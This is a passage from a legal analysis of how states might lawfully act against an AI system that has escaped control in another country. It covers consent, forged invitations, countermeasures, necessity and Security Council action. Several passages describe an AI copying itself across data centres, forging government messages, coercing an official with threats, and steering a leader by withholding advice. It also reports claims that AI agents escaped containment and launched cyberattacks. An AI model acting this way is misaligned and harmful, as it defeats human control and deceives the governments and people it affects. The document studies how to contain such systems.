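Even an undisputed government may lack the right to bring foreign troops into a civil war. In the Nicaragua case the International Court of Justice described intervention as "allowable at the request of the government of a State". Some lawyers conclude that the government's consent is always enough. Others, including Corten, think a people must be free to settle its own political future, so outsiders may not decide the contest for either side. The Institut took the second view in 1975, when it told foreign states not to send troops or weapons to either side in a civil war. It allowed economic or technical aid that was unlikely to affect the outcome, and some help to one side if the other had already received unlawful foreign support. Its 2011 resolution, which covered only unrest short of civil war, condemned military assistance whose object is "to support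 an established government against its own population".

Governments that send troops seldom admit to taking sides in an internal conflict. They say they are fighting terrorists or countering another country's interference, as Saudi Arabia did in Yemen and France did in Mali in 2013. Nolte finds that other states mostly accept help against secessionists or a military coup, but object more when foreign troops face a popular uprising.

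A runaway AI is an easier case, because it is not part of the population and has no right to choose a government. Helping to stop it is closer to the limited operations that Nolte considers permissible, such as guarding vital installations and transport routes. The argument weakens if people have taken sides. Suppose protesters have occupied a data centre and the president calls the software they use a runaway AI. Foreign troops who cleared the building would be suppressing the protest, even if the letter of invitation asked them only to stop an AI. Corten judges an intervention by its object and effects, which are easier to establish than the intervening government's private motives.

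### When a functioning government asks for help

If the host government still works and asks for help, the main questions concern the scope of its consent. Permission to send engineers into a power station does not cover bombing it. If the AI copies itself from one data centre to another and the invitation names only the first, the foreign commander has to ask again before acting at the second. The International Court of Justice applied such limits strictly in 2005, when it ruled on Uganda's operations in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Congo had let Ugandan troops act against rebels near the border, but the Court held that this consent was not open-ended and did not extend to operations deep inside the country.

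Under Article 20, consent also removes only the wrong done to the state that gave it. If the host agrees to a shutdown of its power grid and the blackout spreads to a neighbour, the neighbour keeps whatever claim it has. The International Law Association's *Use of Force* (2022) notes that consent cannot set aside humanitarian law or human rights law, so foreign forces would still have to spare civilians as far as those rules require.

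Nolte adds that invited forces must not displace the inviting government's political control. Foreign engineers who rebuild the ministries' networks could unintentionally come close to doing so. If only they hold the administrator passwords, the host's officials need their permission to read the government's own files. An invitation should therefore require the engineers to hand over the passwords by a fixed date.

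### When the government cannot speak, or contradicts itself

An AI that takes over a country's telephone and data networks could isolate the country's leaders while leaving them physically safe. They would still be the government, because the police may still obey them and an AI that disrupts the country without governing it is not a rival government. Kuwait's government went into exile after Iraq invaded in 1990, and other states accepted its requests for help because a foreign attack had driven it out. A state that has lost control to an AI could argue by analogy that no political choice by its people caused the loss, although no court has extended the exception made for Kuwait that far.

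The isolated government still has to express its consent. If nobody can reach the president or the prime minister, the next person in the constitutional order may be able to do so as the "highest available" organ, in Nolte's phrase. An ambassador abroad is a weaker choice, because ambassadors represent the state in daily business but their post does not by itself entitle them to invite an army. The worst choice is someone the intervening states pick after deciding to go in. Before the landing in Grenada, the participating governments had agreed to give Scoon formal authority once their forces had secured him.

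If the president asks for air strikes and the prime minister forbids them, the constitution may give the decision to one of them or to parliament. If it does not, both may have apparent authority, and outsiders have no right to choose the answer they prefer. *Intervention and the Problematisation of Consent* (2023) opens with Venezuela in January 2019, when Juan Guaidó declared himself interim president against Nicolás Maduro and the United States recognised him at once. Each man could in principle have invited a different group of states to intervene. For transitional governments that unite former enemies, Nolte requires the agreement of all the main factions, and the same caution makes sense in an AI crisis. Foreign engineers could start with measures that both officials accept, such as protecting hospitals' power supplies, while the Security Council considers the rest.

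### Forged and manipulated invitations

Requests for foreign troops were forged before computers existed. In March 1938, Hermann Göring dictated by telephone a telegram in which the Austrian minister Arthur Seyss-Inquart would ask Germany to send soldiers. Germany invaded, and Seyss-Inquart later denied sending the telegram. After the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, a UN committee concluded that a request for foreign forces was so serious that "no uncertainty should be allowed to exist" about whether a government had made it.

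AI makes such forgeries easier to produce. In 2025 somebody used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the American secretary of state, in messages to three foreign ministers. In March 2022 a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to surrender. He posted a denial almost at once. A president whose communications were controlled by an AI might have no way to deny a forgery.

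A forged invitation has no legal effect because the state never consented. The intervening government may have believed in good faith that the invitation was real, but on Schmitt's view an honest mistake does not excuse a violation of sovereignty. If the real government later approves the intervention, it waives its claim, but the forgery still does not count as prior consent.

The harder case is a genuine invitation from a leader whom the AI has influenced. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969, lists the defects that can invalidate consent to a treaty, and the Commission uses those rules as guidance for other kinds of consent. They fit a machine unevenly:

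- Coercion of a representative under Article 51 deprives consent of all legal effect. The article requires acts or threats directed against the person but does not say who must make them. An AI that threatened to publish a minister's medical records unless she signed would probably be covered.
- Fraud under Article 49 must come from another negotiating state. An AI that deceived a president on its own initiative would fall outside the wording, unless the intervening state was using the AI or had arranged the deception.
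- Error under Article 48 covers a mistaken belief about a fact that was an essential basis for the consent. A president who asked for air strikes because the AI had shown him false reports of a massacre could rely on it. But a state loses this ground if its own conduct contributed to the error or if circumstances put it on notice. A government that knew an AI was loose in its networks and still trusted its screens would have trouble here.

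None of these covers an AI that only argues well. Suppose it controls which reports reach the president, omits the engineers' advice that a remote shutdown would work, and recommends bombing. Every document she sees is authentic and nobody has threatened her. Human advisers have always influenced rulers this way without invalidating their decisions, and it would be hard to treat persuasion by software as coercion without putting many ordinary government decisions in doubt. If the omission leaves her with a false belief about an essential fact, error is the best available argument for invalidating her decision.

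The difference between coercion and error affects the legal position of forces already deployed. Error makes consent voidable, so the host has to invoke it, while coerced consent is void from the start. But Article 69 of the Convention protects acts performed in good faith before anyone invoked the invalidity, and only the party responsible for the fraud or coercion loses that protection. By analogy, a foreign air force that relied in good faith on a manipulated president's request might have acted lawfully until the host challenged the request. An air force that had reason to suspect manipulation and did not check would find good faith hard to prove.

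### Making an invitation credible

The United Nations had to authenticate a message from an isolated head of state in 1983. Scoon had sent word that nobody could speak for Grenada at the UN without his permission. The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1983) records that the Secretary-General confirmed the message with him by radio, and then asked for a signed letter before forming a view on who represented the country. The dispute concerned a seat in a meeting. An invitation to use force deserves at least as much care, and would be more credible if the governments involved took the following steps:

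- Two senior office-holders sign the request on paper, and state which law gives them the authority to make it.
- A foreign ambassador meets them in person, away from any phone or computer, and confirms the text. If travel is impossible, both sides use code phrases that they agreed before the crisis and never stored on a network.
- The intervening state asks the host's diplomats abroad whether they know of the request. In August 1968 it was a Czechoslovak representative who told the Security Council that foreign troops had entered without his government's knowledge.
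- The letter names the sites, the permitted methods, an end date, and the people who may change or cancel it.
- The governments send the letter to the Security Council and publish it before the operation begins. Scoon's safety was a reason for secrecy, but the delay fed the suspicion that he had signed afterwards.

A digital signature is a poor substitute for the meeting because it proves only that someone used the right key, which the AI may have stolen. The meeting can confirm who signed the letter, but it may not show whether that person understood the situation. The ambassador should therefore bring evidence from outside the host's networks, let the leader discuss it with engineers she trusts, and then ask whether she still wants the operation.

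These checks might take a day or more, while the AI goes on spreading. The amount of checking should depend on how much harm a false invitation would do. A telephone call could be enough to move foreign engineers to the border, since they can turn back, but an air strike should require more checking because it cannot be undone. A treaty could settle some of these procedures years ahead.

### When the host withdraws its consent

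A government may withdraw an invitation, and in the Congo case the Court held that withdrawal requires no particular formality. President Laurent-Désiré Kabila's first statement, in July 1998, ordered Rwandan troops out but was ambiguous about Ugandan troops. The Court found that Congo had withdrawn its consent by 8 August at the latest, after Congolese officials accused Uganda of invading. Uganda could not rely on the earlier permission for anything its forces did after that. The International Law Association's committee considers troops who overstay to be using force even if they never fire a shot, and the UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression also covers overstaying.

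An AI could forge a withdrawal of consent to get the foreign engineers removed. A forged withdrawal legally leaves the original consent in place, but the foreign state would have to prove the forgery, and it would violate the host's sovereignty if it treated a genuine withdrawal as forged. The safest response is to stop all destructive work, keep the engineers where they are for a few hours, and confirm the message through the same people and methods that authenticated the invitation.

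A forged refusal has a different effect if no operation has begun. Exposing the forgery shows that the government did not refuse, but not that it agreed, so the foreign state still has no consent.

If the host state has genuinely withdrawn its consent, the foreign forces must leave, even if the AI is still running and the decision looks reckless. They may need some time to leave safely, and an engineer halfway through isolating a power station should not abandon the controls. But the intervening state cannot use unfinished work as a reason to stay. If it believes the AI will now harm its own people, it must find a legal ground that does not depend on the host's consent.

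## Acting without force: countermeasures and the plea of necessity

Without the host's consent, an affected state can still act from within its own borders by blocking the AI's traffic, ordering its own cloud companies to close the AI's accounts, and seizing any servers on its soil that hold a copy. These steps normally need no special justification under international law. Neither does retorsion, which means unfriendly acts that break no legal obligation, such as recalling an ambassador or ending voluntary aid.

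The legal difficulty begins when engineers in one country enter a computer in another without permission and stop the program running there, for example by freezing it, cutting the machine off from the network or wiping the disks. Governments disagree about whether such an operation needs a legal excuse.

### Whether entering a foreign network is itself a wrong

The UK government's *Application of international law to states’ conduct in cyberspace* (2021) holds that a prohibition must be clearly established in a treaty or in custom, and that the general concept of sovereignty is not a sufficient or clear basis for a specific rule about computer networks. For operations below the level of force, the remaining limit is the ban on coercive intervention. Britain's examples of operations that might breach it are manipulating an election result, undermining a financial system and targeting essential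 medical services. Freezing a runaway AI on a rented foreign server would do none of these. If the same server also ran the host state's hospitals, the operation would come closer to targeting essential medical services.

France takes the opposite position in a 2019 defence ministry statement, quoted at length in the CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*. Opinio Juris' *France's Declaration on International Law in Cyberspace* (2019) explains that another state violates French sovereignty if it compromises a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and that penetration alone is enough. Foreign engineers on a rescue mission would probably compromise all three by reading the AI's logs, altering its files and taking the server offline, and France makes no exception for good motives.

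An early CCDCOE tally lists Austria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Germany, Iran and the Netherlands alongside France as accepting sovereignty as a binding rule. Only Britain had rejected it, with support from the US Defense Department's general counsel. But those who accept the rule disagree about what breaks it. Most of the *Tallinn Manual*'s experts look at effects, and would not count merely planting malicious code as a violation. *Violations of Territorial Sovereignty in Cyberspace* objects that sovereignty includes the exclusive right to regulate entry. The 1986 ruling on American flights over Nicaragua supports that objection, since the flights violated sovereignty without damaging anything. Under the effects test, pausing a program for a day might be lawful, but permanently disabling a machine by wiping it probably would not be.

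A government planning a remote shutdown would be wise to assume it needs a legal excuse, because the host state may well hold the French view.

The intervening state must also keep its operation below the level of force, which a cyber operation can reach on its own. Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010 and reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, physically damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges by changing their speed, according to the Australian Army paper *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. To decide whether a cyber operation is a use of force, Britain compares its effects with those of conventional weapons. France does the same but does not rule out that an operation could be force without causing physical damage. It would consider, among other things, whether the military carried out the operation and what it targeted. Under the French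 approach, a military cyber unit that cut a city's power to stop an AI could therefore be using force even if the grid was not damaged.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful but non-forcible act that a state takes to make another state comply with its obligations. The International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility set conditions for countermeasures, and most of them are hard to apply when a state has lost control of its AI.

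A state may take countermeasures only if the host has first broken an obligation towards it. A private company's AI does not usually act for the host in law, so the breach would normally have to be a failure of due diligence. France accepts countermeasures for such a failure. Britain does not accept due diligence as a binding rule for cyberspace, so it would struggle to find a breach, but it would less often need one because it does not think sovereignty by itself makes low-level cyber intrusions unlawful. Lawfare describes the sovereignty rule as a possible "normative firewall", since it makes such intrusions unlawful and so lets the victim respond with countermeasures. The rule is useful against a hostile government's hackers but does little against a company's runaway AI, because even France's version covers only attacks attributable to a state.

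If the host took all reasonable care, it has breached no obligation and countermeasures are unavailable, however much damage the AI is doing. The affected state must judge this from outside, perhaps without seeing the regulator's files or the company's logs, and it bears the risk of error. If a court later finds that the host did take reasonable care, the remote shutdown was wrongful unless another excuse applies.

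Under Article 49, a countermeasure must also aim to induce the responsible state to comply. Switching off the AI from abroad puts little pressure on the host's government and mostly does the government's job for it. A more conventional countermeasure would be to freeze the host's assets until it cut the data centre's power. France defines the purpose of countermeasures more broadly, to include protecting its own interests. A remote shutdown fits this definition better, though it is not clear that other states accept it.

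Article 52 requires the injured state to call on the host to comply, announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate. It allows urgent measures without that announcement if they are necessary to preserve the injured state's rights. Britain and France say that a state may sometimes take countermeasures in cyberspace without prior notice. Britain's reason is that a warning could expose secret capabilities and defeat the measure. The argument for skipping notice is stronger if the AI can read the host government's email, but a sealed letter through the embassy might satisfy the rule without warning the AI.

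A countermeasure must be proportionate to the injury, given the gravity of the wrong and the rights at stake. The leading example is a dispute over the Danube. Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed in 1977 to build a joint system of dams, and Hungary stopped work on its share in 1989. Czechoslovakia then built a substitute dam on its own territory and in October 1992 diverted most of the river into its own canal. The International Court of Justice held in 1997 that Hungary had broken the treaty, but that the diversion was not a lawful countermeasure because it was disproportionate, depriving Hungary of its fair share of a common river. Disabling a whole cloud region in response to a breached website would also be disproportionate.

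States should also choose measures they can reverse, as far as possible. Isolating a server is better than erasing it, and engineers who must erase it could first save the other customers' data. Countermeasures may not affect fundamental human rights or the inviolability of embassies and their archives. If an AI copied itself onto an embassy's computers, States could not use countermeasures against that copy.

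Countermeasures are lawful only against the state that committed the breach. If copies of the AI are running in five countries, one government's negligence does not justify intrusions into the other four. The law may also bar a capable ally from taking countermeasures on behalf of a weaker victim. France says that only the victim may take them, while the International Law Commission left the point open in 2001 because state practice was sparse.

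Countermeasures must end once the host has met its obligations. Due diligence is a duty of conduct, so a host that starts to do everything it reasonably can, and repairs the harm caused by its earlier neglect, has complied even if the AI is still running.

A government might want to automate its response because a program can copy itself faster than lawyers can review each step. The Australian Army paper warns that automatic "hack-backs" into other countries would need software capable of complex legal and factual assessments. The software would have to determine whose territory it was entering and, for a countermeasure, whether that state had broken international law.

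### The plea of necessity

The plea of necessity excuses a state for breaking a rule when doing so was the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. It is distinct from the necessity requirement that limits self-defence. Schaller points out in *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* that the plea requires neither prior unlawful conduct nor attribution. It therefore suits an accident better than countermeasures do, because the affected state does not have to accuse the host state of wrongdoing.

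The plea's legal status was long uncertain. The Rainbow Warrior tribunal called the International Law Commission's version controversial in 1990, but in the Danube case the International Court of Justice accepted the plea as part of customary law, though available only in exceptional cases. Arimatsu and Schmitt's *The plea of necessity* (2021) calls it an "oft overlooked response option" to hostile cyber operations. Germany said in 2021 that necessity may permit active counter-operations even where countermeasures and self-defence are unavailable (CCDCOE, *Plea of necessity*). France does not rule out the plea, provided the measures remain peaceful.

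Hungary had relied on necessity to justify abandoning the dams, which it feared would ruin wetlands and damage the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Court rejected the plea, and its reasons show how each condition of Article 25 would apply to an AI case.

**Essential interest.** Hungary easily met this condition. The Court agreed that a state's natural environment can be an essential interest, even if the state's existence is not at stake. Hospitals, drinking water and the power grid would surely qualify, but the statistical files that OpenAI's agent copied from Medicare probably would not.

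**The peril must be grave and imminent.** Hungary failed this condition because the peril was too uncertain. Its government had repeatedly asked for more studies, and a committee of its Academy of Sciences wanted at least five years of monitoring before making a reliable forecast. The Court held that fear of a possible peril is not enough, though a distant peril can count as imminent if it is already certain and inevitable. The Commission accepts some uncertainty about the future, so long as the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A government could meet that standard if its hospitals were losing their records to an AI hour by hour, but it would be in Hungary's position if it acted on a disputed forecast of what the AI might do next year.

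A state can plead necessity only if its act was the only way to protect the interest at risk. Hungary could have tipped gravel into the river to protect its bed, or treated river water for Budapest to drink. These measures would have cost more, but the Court did not regard cost as decisive. An affected state would likewise have to explain why it could not filter the traffic, disconnect the threatened systems or get the developer to revoke the AI's access. Help through other states or international organisations also counts as an alternative. If the host state offers to cut the AI's power that evening, the plea fails unless the harm will come sooner.

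A state pleading necessity must not seriously harm another essential interest. The Court did not need to decide this point in Hungary's case. For AI it could be the hardest condition to meet, because a data centre may host a tax office and an ambulance service on the same machines as the runaway system. Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure in 2024, as van Benthem notes in EJIL: Talk!, and a host state with a similar policy would cite it. Harm to third countries counts as well. Schaller gives the example of shutting down foreign infrastructure on which communications across a larger region depend. Deleting one process from one server is much easier to excuse than taking the whole data centre offline.

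**The state must not have contributed to the danger.** Hungary had asked to slow the works in 1983 and to speed them up in early 1989, and suspended them three months later. The Court found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation it complained of. The Commission disregards incidental contributions, so having sold the host some chips would probably not bar the plea. Suppose, however, that an American company's model ran out of control in a foreign data centre. If poor American supervision had contributed substantially to its escape, the United States could not plead necessity for intervening, even though American engineers might understand the model best.

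A successful plea of necessity relieves the state of responsibility for the intrusion, but the rule it broke still binds it, and it must comply again once the peril ends. The state may also owe compensation. Hungary accepted that it would have to compensate its partner even if its plea succeeded, so a government that wipes foreign servers should expect a compensation claim from their owners' state.

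### The Torrey Canyon and the 1969 convention

The best-known case of a state destroying foreign property to contain an accident is the bombing of the Torrey Canyon. In March 1967 the Liberian-registered tanker, carrying about 120,000 tonnes of crude oil, ran onto rocks off Cornwall, outside British territorial waters. Oil was threatening the coast, and after salvage and other remedies failed, the British government sent aircraft to bomb the wreck and burn the remaining oil. The government stressed the extreme danger and said it had tried everything else first. It gave no legal justification, but no state protested.

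The case resembles that of a runaway AI in that nobody had attacked Britain, Liberia had not caused the wreck, and the damage was spreading. But the bombing is a weak precedent for a right to act. Britain claimed no such right, so its conduct is poor evidence of what it believed the law to be. The ship was also a wreck on the high seas, where no state is sovereign, whereas a data centre stands on a state's territory and usually has people in it. The nearest AI equivalent would be an abandoned floating data centre in international waters.

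Governments then adopted a convention in 1969 that lets a coastal state act against a foreign ship on the high seas after an accident if oil pollution poses a grave and imminent danger to its coast. The coastal state must first consult the ship's flag state, except in extreme urgency, and may draw on a list of independent experts. Its measures must be proportionate to the damage, and it owes compensation if it does more than is reasonably necessary. Warships are exempt. A single disaster led to this treaty in less than three years, but its drafters did not have to persuade any state to accept foreign intervention on land.

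### Why necessity does not excuse an air strike

Necessity would almost certainly not excuse bombing a data centre, even though no state protested when Britain bombed the Torrey Canyon. Under Article 26, none of the excuses in the Commission's Articles applies to the breach of a peremptory norm, a rule so fundamental that states cannot set it aside even by treaty. The ban on aggression is one of the Commission's clearest examples of such a norm.

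A minority argument rests on the difference between aggression and other uses of force. If only aggression breaches a peremptory norm, necessity might still excuse a brief, limited operation that falls short of it. The Commission left room for this argument in 1980, while working on an earlier draft. It distinguished true aggression from limited incursions and did not decide whether necessity could excuse the latter. These included incursions meant to neutralise a source of trouble that threatened to spread across a border, a description that closely fits a runaway AI.

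The Commission was less encouraging in its final commentary of 2001, where it explained that Article 25 is not meant to cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate. Those rules have their own exceptions, and a general plea of necessity would let states avoid the limits on self-defence and the need for a Security Council vote. State practice offers little help. Belgium invoked necessity for its military intervention in the Congo in 1960, but the Security Council did not address the case in those terms. France accepts necessity in cyberspace, but only for peaceful measures.

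Even if the minority is right, its argument probably would not cover an air strike. The UN General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression includes bombardment of another state's territory, though it lets the Security Council decide that a particular act was not grave enough to count. The argument would be stronger if a small team crossed the border, cut the data centre's fibre-optic cable without hurting anyone, and left.

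## Authorisation by the UN Security Council

A state that wants to use force against a runaway AI abroad, without the host's consent and without having suffered an armed attack, needs the UN Security Council to vote to authorise it. The Council can do so even if the host has broken no rule, so the affected state would not have to prove a failure of due diligence, which it must do before taking countermeasures.

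### From a finding to the use of force

The Council's enforcement powers come from Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39 it must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. Breaches of the peace and aggression normally involve one state's forces attacking another, so a runaway AI would have to count as a threat to the peace. The Charter does not define that term, so the Council decides case by case what qualifies.

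After making the finding, the Council can order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade or communications. In an AI crisis it could require every UN member to block the system's traffic, close its cloud accounts and stop chip deliveries to its operators. Article 25 obliges members to comply. Article 41's list is not exhaustive, so the Council could probably also authorise engineers to enter the host's networks and shut the AI down remotely. Cutting the whole country off from the internet would be a poor choice, because the host's own engineers need the connection and copies abroad would keep running.

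Article 42 allows force if the Council considers that non-military measures, such as sanctions, "would be inadequate or have proved to be inadequate". The Council therefore need not try sanctions first, which matters if a program can copy itself in minutes. Because the Council has no army of its own, it authorises willing states to act, usually by "all necessary means".

A resolution passes if at least nine of the Council's fifteen members vote for it and none of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) votes against it. A permanent member can abstain without blocking it. The Council can act quickly when the permanent members agree. It condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 on the day it happened, though it did not authorise force until November.

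Neither a finding under Article 39 nor sanctions under Article 41 permits the use of force. Governments have also stretched old authorisations to cover later uses of force. In 2003 Britain argued that the Council's authorisation of November 1990 had revived and allowed it to invade Iraq, which France, Russia and China rejected. A resolution on a runaway AI should therefore name the system, the sites, the permitted methods and an end date. Without an end date, any permanent member could keep the operation going by vetoing a resolution to stop it.

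### How far "threat to the peace" has stretched

By late 1992 civil war and famine had killed hundreds of thousands of Somalis, and militias were looting food aid. In resolution 794 the Council found that the scale of the human tragedy was itself a threat to international peace. It demanded that the factions stop fighting and authorised states to use all necessary means to make relief work safe. American troops landed six days later. Somalia had no functioning government that could request them, and the Council stressed that the situation was unique.

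After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Council adopted resolution 1373, which treats any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It required every state to criminalise the financing of terrorism, freeze terrorists' assets, deny them safe haven and report to a new committee. In 2004, the Council adopted resolution 1540, which treats the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons as a threat to the peace and requires every state to pass laws keeping those weapons from private groups, secure the materials and control exports. Neither resolution authorised force, and Britain said during the debate on 1540 that enforcement would need a separate decision.

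Resolution 1540 is the best model for regulating AI before a crisis, because it obliges governments to control dangerous technology in private hands. A similar resolution for AI could require governments to license frontier developers and report any escapes of AI systems. At least for AI, such a resolution would also settle much of the argument about whether states have a binding duty of due diligence in cyberspace.

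In 2014, in resolution 2177, the Council called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, although there had been no attack. It based this finding partly on the risk that an uncontained outbreak would lead to civil unrest and undo the recovery of countries that had recently been at war. The Council urged governments to lift travel restrictions and send medical staff and supplies, but it did not invoke Chapter VII or authorise force.

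Members have also refused to broaden the term. In July 2020, after months of dispute between the United States and China over the World Health Organization, the Council said only that COVID-19 was "likely to endanger" international peace. In December 2021, Russia vetoed a resolution that would have made climate change a regular part of the Council's security work, although twelve members supported it.

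### Whether harm inside one country would qualify

In the fourth variant of the case, the harm stays inside the host state. The Charter normally keeps the UN out of a state's domestic affairs, but Article 2(7) makes an exception for enforcement under Chapter VII. In 1995 the appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted that a purely internal armed conflict can be a threat to the peace. It added that the Council's discretion has limits.

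Somalia is the closest precedent for authorising force, since the Council acted there mainly because of suffering inside the country. A government could object that Somalia was at war, whereas an AI disaster might involve no fighting. The Council's response to Ebola meets part of that objection, because the danger came from a disease, not combat. But Ebola had already crossed borders, and the Council responded by requesting help. No single precedent combines harm confined to one country, the absence of armed conflict and an authorisation to use force.

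The Council could lawfully find that a state's loss of control over its AI was a threat to the peace, because Article 39 of the UN Charter does not require an attacker, an intention or a breach of law. The case would be strong if refugees were crossing the border, if the failure of basic services had led to unrest, or if investigators had found the AI trying to copy itself abroad. It would be weak if the AI had only disrupted one company. Authorising force would be a separate decision, and members could reasonably accept that the danger was real but insist on offering the state engineers first.

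### The meeting of 23 September 2026

Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) dates the Council's first formal meeting on AI to July 2023, under a British presidency. In September 2026, France convened the first formal meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

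Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told Council members that AI agents had escaped containment that summer and launched coordinated cyberattacks. He said the agents "took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human" (Stanciuc, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, 2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026) and said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. Anthropic's Dario Amodei feared that AI capabilities might grow faster than developers' ability to control them.

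Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, had been a victim of the July attack. He asked for a duty to share full records of what AI agents do, but he also warned against fear-based narratives and thought the greater risk was that a few companies and countries would hold all the powerful AI. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) sets out the speakers' proposals, which mostly concerned reporting incidents, testing models and agreeing common standards. None would give foreign states a right to enter a country. A reporting system would still help the Council, which has to know what happened before it can determine that there is a threat to the peace.

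The governments disagreed about whether the subject belonged before the Security Council. France argued it did, because AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. Liberia, one of the countries worst hit by Ebola in 2014, agreed. Its ambassador, Lewis Brown, called the Council's involvement "conflict prevention" and wanted safeguards in place before a systemic failure (Channel Africa's *AI beyond human control threatens global security, UN warned*). Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the companies' warnings were right and he would pursue a single set of global safety standards through the G20.

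Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said worries about control were no reason to pause AI development or constrain it with a new global governance structure. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted countries to be free to choose their own AI technology and attacked exclusive alliances and "digital hegemony". He also said technology companies should accept legal regulation and public oversight.

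Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, complained that Western states dominate the Council and said specialised forums should handle AI. His speech, in РАПСИ's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026), lists timely intervention and deactivation among the ways to keep AI under human control, but he said each state should decide on such controls for itself. If Russia held to that view, it would find it hard to vote for a foreign shutdown that the host state opposed.

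The United States could support a resolution about one dangerous system in one country and still oppose global regulation, because such a resolution would not create a governance structure. In the same week, the United States and China also reached a narrow agreement on AI incidents, so they can cooperate on specific issues.

### Five gaps in the Council's preparation

Before the September meeting, *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, a paper from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, identified five gaps in the Council's readiness. The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise, and it does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries. It struggles to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI through its existing mechanisms. It has barely worked out how AI affects findings under Article 39. It has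 also fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

According to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), the Council now has an informal group of experts on technology and security, which first met on 18 November. An informal group can explain how an AI spreads, but it can't inspect a data centre. Whether the Council should create investigators with that power is a separate question.

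The gap over Article 39 would matter most in a crisis. Ambassadors would have to decide within hours whether a failing grid is an industrial accident or a threat to the peace, and how much proof to demand that an AI caused it. They could agree beforehand on indicators such as loss of control confirmed by the developer, spread to other networks, and danger to services that keep people alive. Uncertainty about who is responsible is less of an obstacle to finding a threat to the peace, as the Council's response to Ebola showed, but the Council would still need to know whose assets to freeze or which machines to disable.

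The researchers doubt that the permanent members would agree to a new subsidiary body or agenda item, and recommend adapting existing ones. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found the same caution in a statement on AI that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued in December 2025. The four countries committed to following the security implications of AI but took no position on its governance, because UN members disagree about whether the Council should have a role in it.

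### The veto

The United States and China dominate AI development, as BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) notes, and both have a veto. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on peaceful settlement under Chapter VI, but not when it votes on enforcement under Chapter VII. If an AI escaped control in an American data centre and the United States refused foreign help, it could lawfully veto any enforcement action on its own territory.

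The veto also protects other host states. A permanent member might block action in an allied country, or in one where its own companies run the data centres, because foreign engineers would see their models. It might also fear setting a precedent. A state with that worry can abstain, as China and Russia did on the Kenyan-led mission to Haiti, and a resolution that calls the case exceptional gives it a reason to do so.

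If a permanent member's government had stopped functioning, its ambassador in New York might still vote, perhaps without instructions or on instructions that the AI had forged. If another member challenged the ambassador's credentials, the Council's rules would let the ambassador keep the same rights until the Council decided the matter. If the ambassador stayed away, the absence would probably not count as a veto, since the Council recommended military help for South Korea in 1950 while the Soviet Union was boycotting its meetings.

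Abolishing the veto would require an amendment to the Charter, which each permanent member can block by refusing to ratify it.

### Taking the matter to the General Assembly

The General Assembly adopted the Uniting for Peace resolution in November 1950 for cases where the Council is deadlocked. If a veto stops the Council from acting on an apparent threat to the peace, breach of the peace or act of aggression, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend collective measures. Nine Council members can call the session, and no veto applies because the vote is procedural. After Russia vetoed a resolution on its invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the Assembly met in this way and voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw, but Russia did not comply.

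The General Assembly's 1950 Uniting for Peace resolution mentions armed force only for a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. A runaway AI that nobody had sent would most naturally count as a threat to the peace, so the Assembly would exceed its own procedure if it recommended bombing a data centre. Its recommendations are also not binding. The International Court of Justice held in 1962 that only the Security Council can require enforcement by coercive action, and most lawyers conclude that an Assembly vote cannot legalise force that the Charter otherwise forbids.

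The General Assembly could still recommend that states withhold chips and cloud services, call on the host state to accept engineers, and record how many governments believe that control has been lost. It could also create a peacekeeping force, as it did for Egypt in 1956, but only with the host state's consent.

### Regional organisations

Article 53 of the Charter lets the Council use regional organisations for enforcement but forbids them to take enforcement action without its authorisation. This applies even if a regional organisation knows the local crisis better than the Council does and has more of the host state's trust.

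Some lawyers argue that the Council may approve an intervention after it has begun. The West African bloc ECOWAS sent troops into Liberia's civil war in August 1990 without authorisation, and the Council later praised its efforts. The precedent is uncertain because Liberia's president had asked for help, though he held little more than part of the capital. When NATO bombed Yugoslavia in 1999, the Council voted twelve to three against a Russian draft resolution condemning the bombing, but refusing to condemn an operation is different from authorising it. A state that bombs before it has approval risks a single veto leaving its action unlawful.

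Members of a bloc can also agree to intervention in advance. The African Union's founding treaty gives the Union a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity, which are roughly the crimes that the responsibility to protect covers. The treaty does not list loss of control of an AI. It also would not apply to the most likely hosts of such an AI, the United States and China, because neither belongs to the Union. The United States does belong to NATO, but NATO decides by consensus, so the United States could block action there as easily as in the Security Council.

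## Self-defence against harm that no government ordered

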